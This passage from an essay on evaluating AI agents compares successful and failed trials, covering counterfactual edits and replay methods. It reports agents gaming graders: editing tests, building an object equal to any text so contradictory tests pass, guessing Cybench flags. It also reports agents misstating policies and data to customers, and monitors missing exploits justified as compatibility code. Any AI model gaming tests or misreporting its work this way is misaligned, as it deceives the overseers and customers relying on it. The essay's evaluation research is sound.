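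τ-bench decides success by comparing the final state of the database with a target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this as a rigorous criterion that captures whether the agent understood the task and carried out the correct sequence of actions. But a database comparison cannot detect a false statement to the customer, or a forbidden step that leaves no trace in the final records. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full transcripts, with the policies and the expected solution, and accept a pass only if it met six requirements. The agent had to:

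- obey the policies;
- describe them correctly;
- report data accurately;
- do what it claimed to have done;
- respect the customer's wishes;
- answer the customer's questions.

| Tasks | Model | Trials passed | Passed without a violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
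| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 passes more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but Kimi has more passes without a violation. Someone choosing by pass rate alone would pick the model that violates more requirements.

"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these passes. In the airline passes, actions that violated a policy made up only 24 to 35 percent of each model's violations, while incorrect statements about policies or data made up 35 to 65 percent. Telling a customer the wrong refund amount is a different fault from cancelling a ticket without authorisation, but the study treats every violation as equally disqualifying. Few of these violations are shortcuts, since misquoting a policy does not obviously help an agent reach the target state.

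The labels seem fairly accurate. The researchers examined all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model. They also checked a random sample of 150 of its other findings and confirmed 134. Both checks test for false alarms but provide little evidence about violations the judge may have missed. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts alongside those of its competitors, which is reason for some caution about its lead.

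The manual reading also revealed accidental successes caused by the test. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the trial passed before the agent could carry out the action.

### What successes cannot show without failures

Reading successful trials can establish that agents exploit graders or break rules, and it can measure how often they do so in those trials. Finding out whether the behaviour makes success more likely also requires its frequency among failed trials. The same kind of comparison was needed for Geddes's fast-growing countries.

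The trials that Sahoo and colleagues graded illustrate this, because the researchers kept the failures. Blind retries occurred in 46.0 percent of passes and 44.9 percent of failures, a likelihood ratio of 0.98. Someone who had read only the passes might conclude that persistence helps, or that agents often succeed despite a bad habit, but in these pooled trials blind retries are evidence for neither view. Cyclic patterns, in which the agent repeats the same steps in a loop, occurred in 33.6 percent of passes and 44.5 percent of failures. Their ratio of 1.3 makes them a mild warning sign, although the passes alone would have made them look like a normal part of success.

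Like failures, passes put limits on how common a behaviour is across all trials. The gap between the limits equals the failure rate, so passes give narrower limits than failures for an agent that usually succeeds. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, passes with a violation make up 21 percent of all trials and failed trials make up another 21 percent, so between 21 and 42 percent of all trials have a violation. For Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks, where it failed most of its trials, the limits are 31 and 91 percent.

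A sample of passes also leaves out exploits that didn't work. CAISI found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successful cheating. On Cybench, every model CAISI analyzed tried at least once to guess the secret text that proves a puzzle has been solved, and no guess succeeded. Counting only passes would therefore put the rate of guessing at zero.

Some evaluators therefore look for attempts to cheat in every trial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts attempts even if the agent later reversed them or the environment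 blocked them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which sets very long software tasks, gives each of its 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A first step such as probing the grader scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. Unlike a violation rate among passes, audits like these can distinguish a model that has stopped trying to cheat from one whose attempts have stopped working.

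## Comparing successes and failures on the same task

Evaluators who have read both successful and failed trials still have to decide which successes to compare with which failures. If a delivery robot fails in a crowded hospital and succeeds in an empty office, the two trials differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the robot. A paired comparison reduces these differences by matching successful and failed trials that share an agent, a task or a starting state.

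### What to hold fixed

Holding the agent fixed means comparing one robot's successes with its own failures across many buildings. Differences between buildings can still affect the result, because the robot fails more often in difficult ones. Holding the task fixed means comparing the robots that succeeded at one delivery with those that failed at it, so differences between the robots can affect the result. To hold both fixed, the same robot has to attempt the same delivery several times. Even then the lobby may be busier on one attempt than on another, so an evaluator may also want to match the starting state, meaning where the robot, the furniture and the people are when the trial begins.

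An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A careful robot takes 4 minutes per delivery in a small building and 6 minutes in a large one. A hasty robot takes 3 minutes in the small building and 5 in the large one. These times are the same whether the delivery succeeds or fails. Each robot makes ten deliveries in each building. The careful robot succeeds 9 times in the small building and 5 times in the large one, and the hasty robot succeeds 5 times in the small building and once in the large one.

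| Comparison | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful robot, both buildings | 4.7 min | 5.7 min |
| Hasty robot, both buildings | 3.3 min | 4.3 min |
| Small building, both robots | 3.6 min | 3.2 min |
| Large building, both robots | 5.8 min | 5.4 min |

The time a given robot takes in a given building is unrelated to whether it succeeds. Yet each robot's failures take longer than its successes when its trials are pooled across buildings, because most of its failures happen in the large building. Pooling both robots' trials within each building gives the opposite result, because the careful robot makes most of the successful deliveries. An evaluator could wrongly conclude from the first comparison that taking longer makes these robots more likely to fail, or from the second that it makes them more likely to succeed.

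### Are failed trials longer?

Coding agents show the same reversal. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the successes and failures of three coding agents on two sets of SWE-bench tasks, Lite and Verified. The researchers expected failed trials to be longer because a failing agent probably gets stuck and follows unproductive paths. Failures did take more steps on average for every agent on both sets, from 12.6 percent more for SWE-agent on Lite to 82.5 percent more for OpenHands on Verified. The researchers suggested that stopping trials early could save computation on "doomed attempts". However, they had compared each agent's successes and failures across all its tasks, without allowing for how hard the tasks were.

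Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested in *Beyond Resolution Rates* whether the finding holds when the task is the same. They collected 9,374 trials by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run tests. Nearly every agent had attempted every task once, so the researchers could hold either the agent or the task fixed in the same data.

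Comparing failures and successes within each agent confirmed the earlier result. For all 19 agents, failed trials were longer than successful ones, by 14.0 to 111.9 percent, and every difference was statistically significant.

Comparing successes and failures on the same task requires tasks with both outcomes. No agent had solved 55 of the tasks and every agent had solved 29, which left 416 contested tasks. For each of these, step counts were averaged separately for the agents that solved it and those that failed. With the task held fixed, successes were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6, a difference of about 11 percent. They were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63 percent. If length were unrelated to outcome within tasks, a pattern this strong would arise by chance about twice in a billion times.

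Task difficulty explains the reversal. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. Agents fail mostly on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, so failed trials tend to be long. The longer failures that Majgaonkar and colleagues found are weak evidence that agents get stuck, because an agent that worked in the same orderly way on every task could also produce them.

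The comparison within tasks still doesn't show that persistence helps, because the successes and failures on a task come from different agents. The best agent solved 79.2 percent of the tasks and the worst 15.1 percent. When nearly all the agents solve a task, the few failures come mostly from weak agents, and when hardly any do, the few successes come mostly from strong ones. If strong agents habitually take more steps, as the careful robot takes more minutes, successes will be longer even if no agent would gain anything by continuing. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one trial for each agent on each task, so they could not check whether the same agent does better on the same task when it takes longer.

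Two trials can also be about the same length but proceed very differently. On a Django bug that needed a one-line fix, SWE-agent took 37 steps with Claude 4 Sonnet and 36 with GPT-4. Claude explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and passed. GPT-4 edited the code over and over, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

### Habits that belong to the agent

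Contrasts like this led Mehtiyev and Assunção to examine the order of an agent's actions. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of their steps checking their work also solved more (0.50). They suggest that a monitor could use early editing to flag trials likely to fail.

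Each agent is a single data point in these correlations, so they can't separate the effect of a habit from the effects of everything else about the agent. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task and solved the fewest, but it may have been a weaker model that would also have failed after reading carefully. The correlations also have an exception, a Doubao model in the Trae framework that solved 78 percent of the tasks while spending almost none of its steps on checking.

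Mehtiyev and Assunção found that these habits hardly changed with task complexity, so an agent that edits early does so on easy and hard tasks alike. This consistency is useful when choosing between agents, but it limits the proposed monitor. If an agent edits immediately in every trial, early editing precedes its successes as well as its failures, and the monitor can't use it to predict which trials will fail.

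Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different frameworks had the same outcome on 93 percent of tasks. Pairs that used different models in the same framework had the same outcome on only 47 to 88 percent. An evaluator who has to compare trials by different agents would therefore do better to match the model than the framework.

Contested tasks are also an incomplete sample of what agents get wrong, because they exclude every task that no agent solved. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 unsolved tasks that needed only a short change to one file, comparing the best agent's attempt with the official fix. The agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. They concluded that in 10 of the 12, the agent had misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be. In one task, a chart's resolution doubled each time a user saved and reopened it. The agent changed how the program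 draws charts on different screens, whereas the official fix restored the original resolution before saving.

An official fix is a poor substitute for a sample of successes, because successful agents often depart from it too. On SWE-bench Verified, Majgaonkar and colleagues checked whether each trial had edited all the files and functions that the official fix changed. OpenHands missed at least one function in 85.1 percent of its failures, which would look like a decisive error in a failure report. But it also missed at least one in 72.1 percent of its successes, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Missing a file was less common, occurring in 37.3 percent of failures and 6.4 percent of successes, but its ratio is higher, at 5.8. Some of the 12 unsolved tasks may also have faulty tests, since OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests among the problems that models often fail.

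### Failure patterns that are common in successes

Majgaonkar and colleagues could calculate these shares because they applied the same check to every trial, whether it succeeded or failed. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues at IBM (2026) checked every trial for each of a list of failure patterns. They built a system that reads an agent's past trials and adds corrections to its instructions.

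The system processed 1,200 trials from four benchmarks: IFBench, which tests whether agents follow precise instructions; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document; HoVer, where the agent has to find the documents needed to check a claim; and GAIA, a set of web research tasks. A language model briefly summarized each trial, and the system extracted features that recurred across the summaries. The researchers named a set of failure patterns based on these features, wrote a fixed automatic detector for each pattern, and ran the detectors on both failures and successes.

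The table lists the patterns by their share of failures, as a failure report would. The likelihood ratios follow from the two shares.

| Pattern | Benchmark | Failures | Successes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeats work that an earlier step has done | HoVer | 80% | 92% | 0.87 |
| Skips a required check | IFBench | 68% | 55% | 1.24 |
| Does not recover when a tool fails | GAIA | 61% | 30% | 2.03 |
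| Leaves the key name out of a search | HotpotQA | 47% | 67% | 0.70 |
| Wraps a correct answer in explanation | HotpotQA | 45% | 0% | infinite |
| Loses a key fact between steps | HotpotQA | 32% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Searches with a yes-or-no question | HoVer | 13% | 15% | 0.87 |
| Refuses although the answer is available | HotpotQA | 2% | 0% | infinite |

A developer who saw only the failures would probably start with repeated work, which appears in four out of five of them but is even more common in successes. Skipped checks are the second most common problem in failures, but they are about as common in successes. The wrong output format ranks only fifth, although it never occurred in a successful trial.

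The rows come from different benchmarks, each with its own tasks and agent, so the full list doesn't describe any single agent's faults. The four HotpotQA rows are easier to compare. In the failed HotpotQA trials, leaving a name out of a search is slightly more common than giving the answer in the wrong format. But two-thirds of the successful trials also left out the name, so correcting the searches may not raise the pass rate much.

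Differences in question difficulty could explain the likelihood ratios below 1, so these ratios don't mean that losing a fact helps. An agent may find the answer to an easy question in its first search and not need the fact that would have led it to a second document. Easy questions would then produce both lost facts and correct answers. The shares in the table pool all the questions on a benchmark, so they don't control for difficulty. Its effect can be large. When David and colleagues later tested several ways of improving the agents, differences between tasks accounted for 64 percent of the variation in outcomes on three of the benchmarks. Errors by the automatic detectors are another possible explanation. For example, a rule that detects repeated searches may not distinguish a pointless repetition from a sensible one.

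The output format pattern applies only when the agent has the correct answer but surrounds it with other text. If the grader accepts only the bare answer, all such trials will fail, which would explain the zero for this pattern among successes. The pattern then explains these failures well and is easy to fix, but it reveals little about how the agent finds answers. Unnecessary refusal also has an infinite ratio, but it occurs in only 2 percent of failures, so eliminating it would fix very few trials. Someone planning repairs needs both the ratio and the share of failures.

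David and colleagues list badly constructed searches and lost facts among the dominant failures, and say that a high share among failures indicates a common cause. Their figures for successes undermine this claim, though they acknowledge that a pattern with similar shares among successes and failures doesn't predict failure by itself.

It is less clear how much the comparison helps with repairs. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 57.3 percent after the system had studied one trial per question, 70.3 percent after two and 73.3 percent after three. David and colleagues attribute the low first score to having no question with both a success and a failure. But more trials also give the system more to learn from, and on HoVer they brought no improvement. Withholding each feature's pass rate from the step that writes the corrections lowered the average score by only 1.0 percentage point.

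A comparison needs to record how often a pattern occurs in successes and in failures, not only whether it occurs in both. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has language models code successful and failed trials together, then mark each category as belonging to successes, failures or both. This improves on coding the failures alone, but a mark of "both" would hide differences in frequency. Repeated work, skipped checks and poor recovery from tool failures all occur in both kinds of trial, but only poor recovery is twice as common in failures.

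### The last state two trials share

Counting patterns over whole trials doesn't show where a failure departed from a success. To study this, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and 1,800 tasks for web agents in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. The agents click and type as a person would, while each site's software records a simplified state that includes the current page, any search filters, and the details of each item that the agent has uncovered. The same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

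The researchers could therefore line up a successful and a failed trial of one task and find the last state that both had visited before they separated. They sorted these separations into three types:

- In a wrong branch, the two trials take different actions and neither finishes the task.
- In a delayed commit, the successful trial finishes the task at that point and the failed one carries on.
- In a premature commit, the failed trial finishes at that point and the successful one continues to look around.

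Agents most often began a wrong branch by opening an item's page, which accounted for 33 to 79 percent of wrong branches, depending on the agent. GUI-Owl, a small agent, also began 31 percent of its wrong branches by applying a filter, and two other small agents began 30 percent of theirs by starting a search. Agents that finished too early had usually failed to open an item or visit another page. The three small agents had omitted a search in 10 to 16 percent of these cases, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the two strongest agents.

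Comparing trials of the same task can correct a mistaken label of "wandering", as delayed commits show. After the point where a successful trial finished, GUI-Owl spent 48 percent of its extra actions moving between pages, while OpenAI's agent mostly opened more items and ran more searches. A coder who read only the end of such a trial might well conclude that the agent had lost direction. Aligning it with the successful trial shows that the agent had already reached a state from which the other trial completed the task, so the problem was knowing when to stop.

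Two trials that reach the same state on the website may still differ in which agent ran them or how they got there. Because all the agents use the same sites, the method can match one agent's failure with another's success, and the point where the trials diverge may then reflect a difference in ability. Even two trials by one agent can reach the same page with different histories. Five of the six agents kept only their last three to five screenshots, so which screenshots an agent still had could depend on its route.

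The point where a failed trial separates from a successful one is also not necessarily the mistake. Two successful trials of the same task will often separate too, and opening an item is a common action on any website. To find out whether opening an item is especially common where failures separate from successes, an evaluator could compare these separations with those between pairs of successes. To find out whether a particular action caused the failure, the evaluator would need to restart from the shared state and change that action.

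### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

An evaluator can hold both the agent and the task fixed by running one agent on one task many times. Differences in ability or difficulty then can't explain why some runs pass and others fail. If the evaluator of the careful and hasty robots had compared repeated deliveries by one robot in one building, they would have correctly found that successes and failures took equally long.

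*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixed results on the same task are common. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, ten times. It passed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent all ten times, so it passed some attempts and failed others on roughly 42 percent. The other tasks, including the 22 percent it never solved, don't allow a comparison of successes and failures.

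How many runs an evaluator needs depends on how reliable the agent is. If each run of a task passes independently with probability *p*, the probability that *n* runs include at least one pass and one failure is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent passes a task half the time, three runs have a 75 percent chance of including both a success and a failure. If it passes 90 percent of the time, the chance is 27 percent with three runs and 65 percent with ten. At a pass rate of 98 percent, the chance is only about 18 percent even with ten runs. Comparing successes and failures on the same task therefore takes the most runs for the reliable agents whose successes evaluators are least likely to read.

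The evaluator also has to compare passes and failures within each task before averaging over tasks. Pooling them across tasks would confound the comparison with task difficulty again, because most of the failures would come from hard tasks.

Something must still differ between the runs, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated three possibilities. One was randomness in how a language model chooses its words. Removing it raised the share of tasks passed in all three runs from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for one model and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for another, but lowered it from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a third. All three models still passed some tasks on one run and failed them on another.

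Small differences on the screen may account for part of this. When the researchers made cosmetic changes that did not affect the task, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three attempts fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. Two runs of the same task may therefore start in slightly different states, which can affect the outcome.

Unclear instructions also mattered. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, without giving away the solution. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent passed in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent, and two other models also improved. An agent may read an ambiguous request differently from one run to the next, but the grader accepts only one reading. A coder might label the rejected reading a wrong goal, although a person could have read the request the same way.

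Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried using the comparison to improve the agent's performance. A language model examined several runs of a task, with their outcomes, and wrote a plan that combined what had worked with warnings about what had not. The agent followed this plan in new runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed in all three attempts rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent, and Kimi 2.5's share rose from 38.2 to 42.4 percent. Claude's share fell from 67.3 to 63.2 percent after the first round, then rose to 66.2 percent after the second.

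The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code that made changes the model comparing the runs couldn't see. Even if they're wrong, the results are a reason not to assume that whatever distinguishes successful runs also caused them to succeed. For example, retries and circular searches that follow a fatal mistake will be more common in failed runs, but they didn't cause the failures. As in the case-crossover design, the comparison should cover only what came before the mistake.

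### Defects in every run

Even a perfect set of repeated runs can show only what changes between runs. A mechanism that operates in every trial has a likelihood ratio of 1, as the probability argument showed, and holding the agent and task fixed doesn't alter that. David and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which compares successes with failures, misses by design any defect present in every run. For example, a task that always fails has no successes to compare with its failures.

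They responded by keeping such tasks in their sample and adding a separate check for defects that appear in every run of a given step. This can work when a defect is recognisable on its own, such as a checking step that always returns the draft unchanged. The separate check would not single out the door-following robot's rule, because in ordinary buildings every successful delivery ends at both the door and the shelf.

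## Changing one feature of a trial to see what the agent follows

In buildings where the blue door and the shelf stand together, an evaluator can't tell from reading the trials which one the robot follows, but with a simulator the evaluator can move one of them. The evaluator picks a delivery that succeeded and copies its starting state: the building, the parcel, the people and the robot's position. The evaluator then moves only the blue door to another part of the lobby and runs the robot again. A copy of a trial with one feature changed is called a matched counterfactual trial. The evaluator records whether the robot went to the door, reached the shelf or got lost. A pass or fail label would not be enough, because following the door and getting lost both count as failures.

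The evaluator copies successful deliveries because the robot relies on a shortcut mostly in those. A success also shows that the robot can cope with that building's corridors and glass walls. If the robot gets lost in a copy of a failed delivery, the moved door may not be the cause, since the robot had trouble there before anyone moved the door.

### One hundred copied deliveries

Suppose an evaluator copies 100 randomly chosen successful deliveries and moves the blue door in each copy. The robot takes the parcel to the door's new position in 83 of the copies, reaches the shelf in 9 and gets lost in 8.

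However, moving any door changes the lobby, and that alone might make a robot that seeks the shelf get lost. To measure this, the evaluator makes a control edit, which changes a feature that should not matter by a similar amount. In fresh copies of the same 100 deliveries, the evaluator leaves the blue door beside the shelf and moves a grey door the same distance. The robot reaches the shelf in 93 copies and gets lost in 7.

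The table compares this robot with two others that an evaluator could mistake for it.

| Robot | Blue door moved: to the door | Blue door moved: to the shelf | Blue door moved: lost | Grey door moved: to the shelf | Grey door moved: lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows the blue door | 83 | 9 | 8 | 93 | 7 |
| Loses its way after any change | 2 | 30 | 68 | 32 | 68 |
| Uses the blue door as a landmark | 4 | 9 | 87 | 93 | 7 |

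The first robot gets lost about equally often after either edit, so moving the blue door barely affected its ability to navigate. It completes 84 fewer deliveries than in the control copies, and 83 parcels end up at the blue door instead. The second robot does badly after both edits, so we can't infer anything specific about blue doors from its failures. The third robot needs the blue door to find its way but doesn't go to it. Its success rate after the blue door moves is 9 percent, the same as the first robot's, so we can distinguish the two only by the record of where they went.

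The control edit also accounts for deliveries that fail by chance. The robot occasionally gets lost in any building, but the 100 original deliveries don't include those failures because only successes were chosen. Without a control, an evaluator might therefore blame the moved door for all 8 deliveries in which the robot got lost. The 9 deliveries that still reached the shelf also need checking. The shelf may have been on the way to the door's new position, which would make these successes accidental, as when the CoinRun agent ran into coins.

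### The wall and the coin

An edit of this kind settled whether the CoinRun agent was going right or going to the end wall. The edit let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. This suggests that it stops at such walls less than about 2.6 percent of the time, if at all (the upper 95 percent confidence limit).

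Their second test examined the "critic" instead of the agent's movements. The critic is the part of their training method that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy, which chooses the movements. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin was the only source of reward, but its presence made no discernible difference to the estimates at any stage.

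The two tests point to different cues. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate of reward was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent through it. The critic and the policy of the same trained system had therefore learned different shortcuts. An evaluator who edits a trial has to specify which output the edit affected, because the reward estimate would have supported "go to the wall" and the agent's movements ruled it out.

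### Robot arms that reach for the usual place

Benchmarks for robot arms now include edits much like the moved door. The arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. LIBERO, the usual set of simulated tasks for these models, tests them on the tasks they trained on, with only tiny changes in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task. Success rates mostly fell from over 90 percent to nearly zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The highest remaining rate was 38 percent, which π0.5 achieved on one group of tasks after the objects had moved.

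The trials that Zhou and colleagues describe individually are more informative than a success rate of zero, which doesn't show what the arm was following. The instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers put a can of alphabet soup in the dressing's place, the arm grasped the soup. It might have been reaching for that spot, or for whatever object it saw there. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm still reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air, which favours the first explanation. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters. These cases show that the shortcut exists, but the researchers don't report how many trials had these results.

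*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates, in percent, for three of the models under five of the changes.

| Model | Unedited | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
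| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

The steep falls in success after a camera move are weak evidence of a shortcut, because an arm that can no longer judge distances will fail no matter what it is reaching for. The last column is more useful when its two changes are considered separately. For five models, including π0 and UniVLA, adding unrelated objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target object lowered it a great deal. Adding objects serves as a rough control edit, since it shows that these models can work in a changed scene. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models learned where the target usually is instead of what it is.

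Their work on instructions shows that an edit with little effect can be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 15.6 points when the researchers reworded its instructions, which could mean either that the model handles paraphrases well or that it makes little use of the instructions. To find out which, they gave it a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks but fell substantially on the group with the longest tasks, so the model seems to use its instructions in some settings.

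In a further test, they changed the goal from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry out the original action. Rewording an instruction can't distinguish a model that understands it from one that ignores it, because the right action stays the same. The new goal required a different action, so a model that ignored the instruction would fail.

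Scores on these benchmarks have risen since. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus for its own model, 2.1 points more than π0.5. Training on edited scenes may explain part of the field's improvement. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. Moved objects and changed goals are still difficult. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that strong LIBERO models still collapse under two of the five LIBERO-PRO changes.

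*RageVLA* also describes a neater edit. Its policy receives an explicit list of the objects and their positions, and the researchers changed the listed positions without moving anything on the table, so the task itself became no harder. The policy's behaviour changed, which is direct evidence that it uses the listed positions.

### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

For a coding agent, the suspected cue is often the test suite. An agent may be trying to follow the task description or to make the tests pass by any means, and on an ordinary task both lead to a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated the two by changing the tests to contradict the description. Suppose, for illustration, that the description calls for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The researchers instructed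 the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that does this fails the tests, so a pass almost always means the agent went against the description.

Each task has two altered versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. A language model wrote the changes. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers checked that neither the official fix nor an empty one could pass, and discarded 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. They also used 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but had no standard solutions for checking those.

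GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models that exploited the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 used a wider range of methods. In one trial, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests could both pass.

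The researchers knew which passes were exploits, so they could check how well language models detect exploits by reading the trial record. Two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of them on LiveCodeBench but 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one missed exploit, the agent had justified its code as preserving compatibility with older versions. Audits that rely on a model to read passing trials may therefore undercount exploits on complex tasks.

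The robot with the moved door could still go to the shelf, but an agent on an impossible task has no honest way to pass. GPT-5's 76 percent therefore measures how often it exploits a task when honest work fails, not how many of its ordinary passes are exploits. The models exploited impossible versions of easy tasks more often than impossible versions of hard ones. They could presumably have passed the easy originals by honest work, so the gap between the two rates may be especially large on easy tasks.

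The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 exploited 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest. Scores on the original tasks did not differ significantly between prompts, so an evaluator could not have detected the difference from those scores alone. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the strict prompt had less effect, the researchers tried letting agents flag a task for a person and stop. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but the option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

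A few passes on impossible tasks may not involve cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate dropped to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written unusually permissive code to allow for unexpected tests.

### Rerunning an agent from an altered step

Evaluators of language-model agents can also restore a trial to its state just before a chosen step, change something there and let the agent continue. Researchers have mainly used this method on failed trials to find the step that decided the outcome, so it usually shows what would have turned a failure into a success rather than how the agent succeeds.

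Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran it with a careful control. Their agents did back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. For each of 62 failed trials, another model read the record and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the trial to that step, substituted the action and let the original agent finish, five times. They also replayed the agent's own original action from the same step five times, as a placebo:

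effect of the edit = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. All of these trials had originally failed, but when the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 percent of the time. Grok 4.7, the best of thirteen models, proposed replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance.

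One 44-step trial failed because the agent had not sent the customer a complete email. Several models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five reruns, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model changed the refund amount at step 42, which apparently made things worse. The agent failed all five reruns after that change but succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund.

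Five runs of each version can detect only large effects. If the better email had made no difference, a split of five successes to one or better would occur by chance about 2.4 percent of the time, and a split of three to one or better 26 percent of the time.

The 62 trials are also a selected group. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the task at least twice in three attempts and rarely recovered when they replayed the trial. They left out trials in which the agent ran out of steps, reasoning that one action can't repair inefficiency. Their results therefore provide little evidence about loss of direction.

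Without a placebo, a repair rate is hard to interpret. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed trials. They held a step responsible for the failure if any of three proposed replacements led to a pass. An agent with a 20 percent chance of passing on any fresh attempt would pass at least once in three attempts 49 percent of the time, even if the replacements were worthless. On three of their four benchmarks, they also predicted the outcome after the edit instead of running the rest of the trial. Only 201 of the 555 repairs came from the fourth, where they ran the repaired code.

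Rerunning can also make an early step look more important than it was. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah (2026) points out that an agent restarted at step 2 makes every later decision again, so it may avoid a fatal mistake at step 9 for reasons unrelated to step 2. He proposes restarting the agent at each step without changing anything, and looking for the last step where deciding again still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in artificial examples where he had planted the cause, but he did not validate it on real failures with a known cause.

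Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, give an example of a control edit in text. They studied conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, and suspected that a model's own earlier replies were harming its final answer. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's messages. On 264 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the edit also made the conversations shorter, which might have helped by itself, so they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores still rose by 0.068, so the shorter length evidently did not explain the improvement.

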